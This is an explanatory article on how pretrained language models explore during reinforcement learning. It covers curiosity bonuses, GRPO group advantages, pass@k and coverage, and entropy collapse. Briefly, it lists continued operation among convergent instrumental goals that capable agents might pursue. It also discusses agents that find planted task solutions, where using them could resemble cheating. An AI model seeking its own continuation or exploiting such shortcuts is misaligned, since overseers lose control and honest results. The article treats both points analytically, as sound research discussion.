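# Exploration in Reinforcement Learning of Pretrained Language Models Without Curiosity Bonuses

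## Reinforcement learning on pretrained models, and why curiosity bonuses were invented

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. For decades, most agents started with random settings and no knowledge of their task. On some tasks, such an agent never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Researchers responded by adding a second reward, called a curiosity bonus, which the agent earned for reaching unfamiliar situations or for meeting something it had failed to predict.

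Language models seem to manage without curiosity bonuses. They first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear case. The company trained a pretrained model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with equal rewards for a correct answer and for following the required format, and none for novelty. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This leaves unexplained why game-playing agents needed an extra reward to explore when a model facing competition mathematics, which is hardly an easier task, did not.

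### Policies, rollouts and the need to explore

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given an input. In a video game, the input is the screen and the outputs are joystick moves. A language model is also a policy. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the next token is sampled from those probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto older reinforcement learning. Each token is an action, the situation the agent faces is the question plus everything written so far, and the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete.

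A rollout is one complete output sampled during training. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins, and its prior is the probability distribution over outputs that it learned in earlier training.

Any agent that learns from its own rollouts faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means repeating what has earned reward so far, and exploring, which means trying something else in case it earns more. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an agent that explores too little may never find a reward, and how one that exploits its first finds too hard can settle into mediocre behaviour. The usual remedy in the mid-2010s was the crude ε-greedy rule, under which an agent takes the action it currently rates best but acts at random a small fraction of the time. This works when rewards are common enough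 for random actions to find one.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, became the standard example of a task where random actions almost never earn a reward. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the first points come from a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, split the route to that key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. A random agent has to get through all five, so the probabilities multiply. If it had, hypothetically, a one in ten chance at each stage, its chance of completing the route would be one in 100,000. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate at about one reward per half a million random steps.

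The number of steps needed to find a reward by acting randomly grows exponentially with the length of the route to it. Salimans and Chen show this with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff. One action moves it a step forward, and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. With N positions to cross, random action takes on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward at the end, which is roughly a thousand for ten positions and a million for twenty. Nothing along the way earns a reward, so the agent gets the same feedback whether it falls at the first position or the last.

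DQN, the DeepMind program that learned many Atari games from the screen alone, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of ε-greedy play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). However, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Later agents reliably scored about 2,500 with no special exploration method, but they still could not reach most of the level.

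The same thing happened in simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole or making a jointed body swim. Achiam and Sastry ran a standard learning algorithm on these tasks with rewards so sparse that the agent had to work out a complicated movement before it received any. Without a bonus, the median score over ten runs was zero on every task.

### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus is a reward that designers add for novelty, surprise or learning, on top of the reward for the task:

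total reward = task reward + weight × novelty

The weight sets how much novelty counts against success at the task. The idea is older than the Atari work (Jürgen Schmidhuber published on curious learning machines in 1991), and designers have measured novelty in four main ways:

- Visit counts make the bonus shrink each time the agent returns to the same state, usually as one over the square root of the number of visits.
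- Prediction error pays the agent for the mistakes of a second model, which tries to predict what will happen next.
- Random network distillation pays for the error of a network that tries to reproduce the output of another network, one with fixed random settings, on the current screen; the error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones.
- Learning progress pays for the drop in prediction error after a new observation, so the agent earns most where its predictions are improving.

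Counting how often each screen has appeared doesn't work well in a video game, because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) used a pseudo-count instead. They trained a statistical model on past screens and measured how much the probability it assigned to a screen rose after training on that screen once more. A large rise means the screen is unfamiliar, so its pseudo-count is near zero. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero points.

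Prediction error has a different weakness, the "noisy TV" problem. Static on a television screen is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep earning reward by watching it. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in a game setup that repeated some of the agent's moves at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict which side of the boundary it would land on. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the network to be matched always gives the same output for the same screen. Learning progress also avoids it, at least in principle (there is nothing to learn from static), but takes more computation.

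Burda and colleagues reported a mean score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge with a random network distillation bonus, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent trained only on the bonus, with no task reward, still found more than half the rooms.

Agents trained from scratch did not need curiosity bonuses in general. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of training for each. The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but they did no better than ε-greedy on five of six hard games and typically lowered scores on easy games. The comparison is not conclusive, because Burda and colleagues trained for nearly ten times as long and found gains on some other hard games. Still,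 the argument for curiosity bonuses was always about tasks where random actions almost never lead to a reward.

### One training step for a language model

The training that DeepSeek used is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR: a program checks each answer, and the check is the reward. For mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The most common way of turning those checks into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. One step on one question goes like this:

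1. The current policy writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used sixteen for the model described above.
2. The checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
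4. The procedure adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same push, including the tokens of a bad step that happened to end in a right answer.

The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. Standard GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

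Exploration happens only in the first step, when the policy samples answers. The answers differ because the policy samples their tokens at random, and the reward includes no bonus for variety.

The table gives the advantages for some possible results in a group of eight answers, along with the factor that scales the whole update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this factor is the standard deviation, which equals √(k(8 − k))/8 when k of the eight answers are correct.

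| Correct answers | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Scale of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the mean (0 or 1), so the scores contribute nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice the software sets the advantages to zero.) As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the penalty for drift, if there is one, still changes the model.

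*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation in the third step, because doing so weights questions differently according to their difficulty. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division. This changes how strongly a mixed group counts but has no effect on a unanimous one.

Unanimous groups, in which all answers are right or all are wrong, are common. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. This is under 1% when the model's success rate is 50%, 66% when it is 5%, and 92% when it is 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems whose success rates were estimated from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be unanimous and provide no training signal. The model failed all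 64 attempts on about 4% of the problems, although its chance of solving them may not be zero.

One response is to discard such groups. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep sampling until every group in the batch is mixed. When they added this filter to their other changes, their AIME 2024 score rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change, though the order of the changes may have affected that. Filtering avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Yu and colleagues also saw entropy collapse, in which the policy quickly concentrates its probability on fewer options early in training, and its rollouts then become nearly alike.

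Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a standard measure of whether sampling can find an answer at all. DeepSeek's AIME figures above are pass@1. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, that chance is 34% for eight attempts and 96% for 64.

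A model with eight wrong answers is in much the same position as an Atari agent that has never touched the key. A curiosity bonus would break the tie, because wrong answers that earned different amounts for novelty would no longer all have an advantage of zero. (Whether the push would then be towards a right answer is another matter.)

An untrained policy would fail to find reward far more often than a pretrained one. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Yang and colleagues. A policy that drew uniformly from it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^51 attempts, far less often than random play reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, started at 15.6% on AIME. On a problem with that success rate, a group of sixteen answers would contain at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. The reward was sparse because it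 came only at the end, but the pretrained model's prior made it easy to find.

### The convergence thesis

A convergent instrumental goal is one that agents with different final goals would tend to pursue because it helps achieve many of those goals. Information is a common candidate, along with resources and continued operation, because an agent that knows more about its surroundings can generally make better choices, whatever its goal. On this view, information-seeking (choosing an action because its result will improve later choices) should appear in capable agents even when nobody rewards it directly.

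Designers first had to add curiosity bonuses to get agents to explore, and later trained language models successfully without them. One could read either fact as a sign that no such general tendency exists. It is unclear whether strong priors make engineered curiosity unnecessary in general, or only on problems that the base model can already solve some of the time. If they do make it unnecessary, it is also unclear whether that counts against the thesis, since the people who wrote the training text may have already done the exploring.

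## Four things called exploration

Papers on language models use "exploration" for at least four things, and a model can explore in one sense but not in the others. The table gives a definition and a test for each.

| Notion | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | The policy's outputs for the same input differ | Sample the same question many times, then measure entropy or count distinct answers |
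| Coverage | Good answers have enough probability for sampling to find them | Measure pass@k for an affordable number of samples |
| Information-seeking | The agent chooses an action because its result will improve later choices | Remove the later choices and see whether the preference for that action disappears |
| Curiosity | The agent values learning in itself | Offer information that cannot affect any later choice, at a small cost, and see whether the agent still takes it |

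Samples alone are enough to measure variation and coverage. Testing for the other two requires changing the agent's situation, because an agent can take an informative action by accident or out of habit.

### Variation and coverage

Research on RLVR mostly measures variation and coverage. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, use pass@k and entropy as their two main measures of exploration. The entropy at one position in the text is

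H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where the sum runs over every token t that could come next. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Deng and colleagues also count the tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability, and they treat a higher number as a sign of stronger exploration. That only makes sense if the extra options include some good ones. A model that answered every algebra question with a random number would have plenty of variation and would almost never be right.

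Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage more exactly. They compare the model with a target policy that does well on the task, and ask how often the target's answers are at least N times more likely under the target than under the model:

Cov_N = Pr[ target probability / model probability ≥ N ]

A lower value is better, despite the name. Suppose the target gives a good answer half the time and the model gives it one time in a thousand, so the ratio is 500. A hundred samples from the model will contain the answer about 10% of the time, and a thousand will contain it 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about N samples and keeps the best.

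They are more cautious about reinforcement learning, where they say the role of coverage is less well understood. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence. In its experiments, models rewarded only for producing a target quotation failed to learn it if they had given it almost no probability beforehand. We would expect this if every group of rollouts scored zero.

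High temperature shows how variation and coverage come apart. Temperature is a setting that flattens the policy's probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 2, for example, odds of 9 to 1 between two tokens become 3 to 1. Raising it gives more variation, but the effect on coverage depends on the model and the task:

- On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that a base model's pass@100 climbed to 91% at a temperature of 2.6. Beyond that it fell, as too much probability went to tokens that made the code invalid.
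- On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) measured a pass@16 of 91.8% at a temperature of 1.0 and 82.4% at 1.8. On AIME 2024, temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5 each solved one more problem out of 30.
- *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compared higher temperatures with varying only the first token of the reasoning. The higher temperatures generally did worse, especially with few samples, so it seems to matter where in an answer the variation comes.

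Sampling at a high temperature is not information-seeking, because it flattens the probabilities by the same rule whether or not there is anything to learn. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* follows Sebastian Thrun's 1992 classification, which counts this kind of sampling and ε-greedy as "undirected" exploration. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) explains that the probabilities such methods sample from do not represent the agent's uncertainty. Two actions can have equal probabilities because the agent has tried both a thousand times, or because it has tried neither.

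### Information-seeking and curiosity

Whether information is worth seeking depends on how many choices are left. Suppose one slot machine always pays 50. Another pays either 80 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability, and the player does not know which. With one play left, the known machine is better, since the unknown one pays 40 on average. With six plays left, staying with the known machine earns 300, but trying the unknown one first and then playing the better machine earns 365 on average.

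Psychologists use a version of this choice, called the Horizon Task, to study people. Each game begins with four plays on prescribed machines, which controls what the player knows. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and researchers compare the first free choice in the two conditions. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 1,392 participants. They chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six free choices, so they pass the test for information-seeking.

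They also became less predictable. Neural networks that Luo and colleagues trained on the data predicted 81% of first choices when there was only one choice to make, but 73% when there were six. The gap remained with every type of network tested, which suggests that much of the extra variability is truly random. Variation can therefore be part of information-seeking if it increases when there is more time to use the information it produces, but a fixed temperature does not adjust in this way.

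*CogBench* (2024) gave the Horizon Task to language models. It scores a choice as directed exploration if the model picks the machine it has seen less often. A model choosing at random would do that half the time, so better evidence is a difference in how often it does so between games with one choice left and games with six.

People also seek information they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept pain to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early. Knowing could not change what they won, yet they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. This looks like curiosity, although *Curiosity or savouring?* suggests that people may sometimes want to enjoy good news in advance. *Metacognition of curiosity* suggests that curiosity may develop because information is generally useful. If so, it could grow out of information-seeking and persist even when the information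 has no use.

### Pure noise

Designers want curiosity bonuses to reward learning, but many reward something that only usually accompanies it. A bonus for prediction error, for example, rewards two kinds of error that Burda and colleagues distinguish: errors due to too little data, which more experience fixes, and errors due to randomness, which persist. The second kind causes the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a noisy TV in a simulated maze, with an action for changing the channel, and confirmed that randomness can cause trouble for agents that receive this bonus.

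Noise can severely impair an agent that explores using a simple prediction-error bonus. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested such an agent in a grid where half the squares were predictable and the other half showed 200 new coin flips on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average error on the predictable half was still 7.11. The unavoidable error on the noisy half was about 7.07, so the agent had apparently learned almost nothing about the predictable squares.

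Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that some bonuses favour noise even when useful information is available for free. In their example, an alarm will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off.
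- Playing keeps the display on, and it shows random digits and colours as the agent presses buttons. The agent never gets the answer about the alarm.

Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. The agent can hear the alarm either way, and it learns nothing from the display because it already knows the odds behind it. An agent that inspects could imitate the display by flipping coins. If it plays instead, it can't recover the answer it skipped, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later.

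A count bonus still favours playing. Viteri and colleagues used a pseudo-count bonus like that of Bellemare and colleagues. With the display off, the agent keeps seeing the same blank observation, and the bonus for it shrinks. If the alarm never rings, an agent that inspects collects a total bonus of about 15 over 64 steps, while an agent that keeps pressing buttons can collect about 23. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. A bonus for surprising observations has the same result if the agent discounts later rewards at all.

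Information gain, which rewards changes in the agent's beliefs about which possible world it is in, does better because it favours inspecting over any finite horizon. Over unlimited time without discounting, however, both options earn the same total, because an agent that hears nothing for long enough becomes nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. Two other bonuses based on changing beliefs fail differently in a second example. They favour learning three facts one at a time over learning the same three and a fourth all at once, because several small changes of belief can add up to more reward than one large change.

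These proofs are about policies that maximise a bonus exactly. An agent in training might never find such a policy, or might learn something useful on the way to it. Still, the proofs show that a curiosity bonus can end up rewarding variation in what the agent sees.

People can also be drawn to noise. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* describes participants who kept returning to a random part of an artificial environment. The attraction weakened but persisted when they had no prospect of a better reward. Novelty explained their behaviour better than information gain did.

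### The training process and the policy

Both the training process and the policy can explore during RLVR. The training process samples many rollouts, scores them and changes the model's weights, while the policy generates only one answer in each episode.

When a model generates a group of sixteen rollouts on a geometry question, they all start from the same text, and each is generated without access to the others. If one rollout shows that a certain substitution doesn't help, another may still use a thousand tokens trying it. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general waste in parallel sampling, since potentially useful information in one response is unavailable to the others. Training uses the results only after the rollouts have finished, so the benefit goes to the updated policy.

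Standard RLVR doesn't reward a rollout for being informative. A wrong answer that ruled out a promising method gets the same score as gibberish. The policy therefore has no incentive to try something because it would help other rollouts of the same prompt or the next update.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in methods that train agents to adapt quickly to new tasks. The usual calculation ignored how an agent's early samples affected its performance after adapting. They added a term that credits those samples with the later reward. In a related method, they removed the reward from certain exploratory episodes, so the agent could benefit from them only through what it learned.

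*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The agent gets up to three consecutive attempts at a task and can read its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them. Training also credits each attempt with part of the reward from later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. If the first attempt fails and the second earns a reward of 1, the first gets credit for about 0.6 (ignoring any discount within an attempt), whereas under standard training it would get none.

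The standard training process samples from the current policy and learns from the results, so it isn't directed at gaining information either. DAPO's filter, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, comes a little closer, but it acts only after the model has written the answers. Training depends on the policy for variation among the rollouts and for coverage, meaning that some of them are correct.

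### Backtracking in a chain of thought

A model that writes "wait, let me try another approach" halfway through an answer may be seeking information within its own episode. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this reflective exploration in *Beyond Markovian*. The model takes a step, returns to an earlier point and goes a different way. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee this behaviour, because once training has found the right answer to a problem, the best policy for that problem is to write it directly, and a detour only adds tokens.

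Their argument fits a policy that can memorise its training problems. On a new problem, a model has no stored answer to write out. Its input includes everything it has written so far, so a failed attempt can inform the next step. If the final answer is correct, the reward goes to the same rollout that did the checking. Task reward can therefore reinforce gathering information that is used within the same episode, though it cannot reinforce gathering information that only helps a sibling rollout.

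Backtracking counts as information-seeking only if the model uses the result. To test this, one could change the outcome of a check and see whether the rest of the answer changes, or see whether the model stops checking when it can no longer act on what it finds. The words alone are poor evidence. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) notes that "Wait" may signal either a real change of approach or rumination, and that telling them apart would require another model as a judge.

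*First Try Matters* (2025) studied what reasoning models do after proposing their first answer. Over 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. A check that confirms an answer may still be useful. However, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if they were checking where they were most likely to be wrong.

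### The argument that language model agents are not curious

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language model agents explore stochastically, not curiously. They mean systems that act in an environment, for instance by running commands or carrying out research. (Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped found the study of artificial curiosity, is one of the authors.) They set out five conditions, which they call commitments:

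1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about the model's own output do not count.
2. Those predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. The improvement lasts beyond the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can read at once.
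5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone has given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended work, where nobody has specified the question.

The main example is an agent investigating a new material. A stochastic explorer generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious explorer considers several competing hypotheses at once and predicts the result of each experiment under each hypothesis. It runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them, updates its hypotheses and uses the result in later steps. An experiment is useless to it if every hypothesis predicts the same result, even if the experiment is novel.

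The case against current agents starts with the model's weights, which stay fixed while it is in use. Temperature, tree search and retrieved documents change the model's input or how one samples from it, but not the function from input to probabilities. Bonuses for producing unusual text also fail, because they measure the model's output and not its environment. Amayuelas and colleagues do think the first four conditions are achievable. They give the example of WorldLLM, which revises written hypotheses about its environment without changing the model's weights.

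Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. One is that models already learn from their context, so their predictions improve as observations accumulate. They accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that it does not make the agent choose actions for what it will learn, and that the improvement disappears once the observations drop out of the context. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that motivating such choices is difficult, because in general one cannot derive an unbiased reward for learning progress from such a model's prediction errors. It is possible in settings without a time dimension, such as choosing which data points to label.

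Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is not enough, citing *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returned the solution, but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, three models found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in 37% to 50%.

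This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model might ignore a file labelled as the solution because using it resembles cheating. The behaviour also varied greatly with the setup. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of discovered solutions it used from 18% to 46%. The weights were the same in both cases, so they alone can't explain the behaviour.

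The last objection is that reinforcement learning does update the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that the updates happen between episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates in the current one. This reply is convincing and follows from the difference between the training process and the policy.

The point about fixed weights is weaker. A program that keeps a running average has fixed code, but its estimate improves as it receives more numbers. Amayuelas and colleagues largely concede this for learning in context, so their verdict depends on whether agents choose actions for what they will learn. This is a question about behaviour, and inspecting a language model's design cannot settle it, because the relevant computation may happen inside the network. They say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in such cases, which is a weaker claim than their general one that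 current agents explore stochastically.

The fourth condition also seems too strict. A person who can no longer form lasting memories might still be curious about what is in a box and open it to find out. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful, but it is odd to make it part of the definition.

The more important problem is that the third condition blurs curiosity and information-seeking. An agent passes the proposed test if it prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally good for the task, and loses that preference when its internal reward for learning is removed. An agent that investigates only to do its task better has no such reward to remove, so it would fail. Yet it could behave exactly like the curious explorer in the material example, running the experiment that best separates its hypotheses because that is the quickest way to find a good material. It would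 not be curious in the sense of valuing learning in itself, but it would be doing what the convergence thesis predicts.

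## Why output entropy falls during training, and what the fall means

RLVR depends on variation among rollouts but tends to reduce it. Researchers usually track this variation with the policy's entropy H, which is the token entropy −Σ p(t) log p(t) averaged over all token positions in a batch of rollouts. With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice with odds of 99 to 1 has 0.056 nats. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of options, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

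Language models have low entropy even before reinforcement learning, because spelling, grammar and arithmetic leave little choice about most tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model that many of the experiments below use, starts at roughly 0.25 to 0.37 nats, or about 1.3 to 1.4 effective options per token.

### The early fall

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and coding, mainly with GRPO, and also tried RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, which estimate advantages in other ways. Their default setup did nothing to protect entropy, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

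Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept declining towards zero. Averaged over 11 runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in validation accuracy. By step 800 these shares had reached 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training produced only 7% of the accuracy gain.

Accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve:

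R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is validation accuracy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and training set. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. The number reaches its minimum of one at H = 0, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. At any point in training, the gain still available is a(exp(H) − 1). A model whose entropy has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05 has already made 92% of the gain that was available at 0.5.

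Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all produced the same curve for the same model and data.

A close fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two adjustable constants could link them even if something else drove both. Cui and colleagues also say that the relationship may not be universal, and they claim the ceiling only for training without intervention to control entropy.

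In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra term that kept entropy close to its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% in the run where entropy collapsed. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy, even though ordinary training both improves the model and lowers its entropy.

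### Why reinforcing correct answers narrows the policy

A language model gives every option a score called a logit, written z, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

How a small change in the logits affects entropy follows in three steps:

1. Raising a single logit z(a) by a small amount changes the entropy by −p(a)[log p(a) + H] times that amount.
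2. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a)[log p(a) + H]Δz(a).
3. The average of log p(a) is −H, so the bracket measures how far log p(a) lies above its average. That makes the sum a covariance, and ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz).

If training changes the logits by a step size η times some direction u, the change in entropy is ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log p, u). Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of options that are already likely or lowers those of unlikely ones, and rises when it does the opposite.

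Applying this to reinforcement learning requires a rule that connects logit changes to advantages. Cui and colleagues give two versions, one for the ordinary policy gradient, which follows the slope of the expected reward, and one for the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a per-token estimate for training that makes only one update from each batch of rollouts. All three assume that training can move each logit independently, but a real network computes its logits from shared weights.

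| Update rule | Logit change | Entropy change | Result in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | η·p·A | −η·Cov(log p, p·A) | −0.024η |
| Natural policy gradient | η·A | −η·Cov(log p, A) | −0.140η |
| Policy gradient with one update per batch, per-token estimate | (not stated separately) | −η × average of A(1 − p)²(log p + H) | −0.102η |

In the table, A is the advantage. All results in the last column have the same sign, but their sizes are not comparable because a step size means something different under each rule.

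For the example, suppose a model has two strategies that solve a problem. It uses one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3, and it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.1. The mean reward is 0.9, so the advantage is 0.1 for either correct strategy and −0.9 for a wrong answer. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would scale all three equally.)

| Option | Probability | Advantage | Logit change, ordinary gradient | Logit change, natural gradient |
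|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct strategy | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06η | +0.1η |
| Rare correct strategy | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.03η | +0.1η |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09η | −0.9η |

Under the ordinary gradient, the common strategy gains on the rare one, although both are equally good, because the model samples the common one twice as often and so training reinforces it twice as often. Entropy starts at 0.898 nats and falls by about 0.024η. Raising the common strategy's logit reduces entropy by 0.014η and lowering the wrong answer's logit reduces it by 0.013η, while raising the rare strategy's logit increases it by 0.003η.

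The effect accumulates over training. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps until only 1% of answers are wrong, the ratio between the two correct strategies grows from 2:1 to about 4:1, even though both earn the same reward.

The two strategies have the same advantage, so the natural gradient changes their logits equally and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 2 to 1. Entropy still falls, but only because wrong answers disappear, and it levels off at 0.64 nats. Natural gradients take too much computation for routine use on language models.

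Measurements on real models broadly agree with this account. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was large early, when entropy was falling fast, and smaller later. It was also larger on easy problems, where the model's preferred answers are usually right.

A small fraction of tokens had a very large covariance. At the first training step, covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

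Jin and colleagues separated the effects of right and wrong answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, entropy ended at 0.015 nats. With only tokens whose advantages were zero or less, it ended at 0.88 nats, well above the starting value. A sampled token is usually a likely one, so rewarding it concentrates probability on it, while penalising it spreads probability to the alternatives.

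### Ways of keeping entropy up

Several methods slow or prevent the entropy collapse by changing different parts of the update. None of them rewards novelty as a curiosity bonus would.

**Clipping limits.** GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep the model from changing too much, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. In the standard setting, a token from a correct answer stops contributing once this ratio passes 1.2, and a token from a wrong answer stops once the ratio drops below 0.8. The upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 (called clip-higher), which lets the probability of rare tokens in correct answers rise further.

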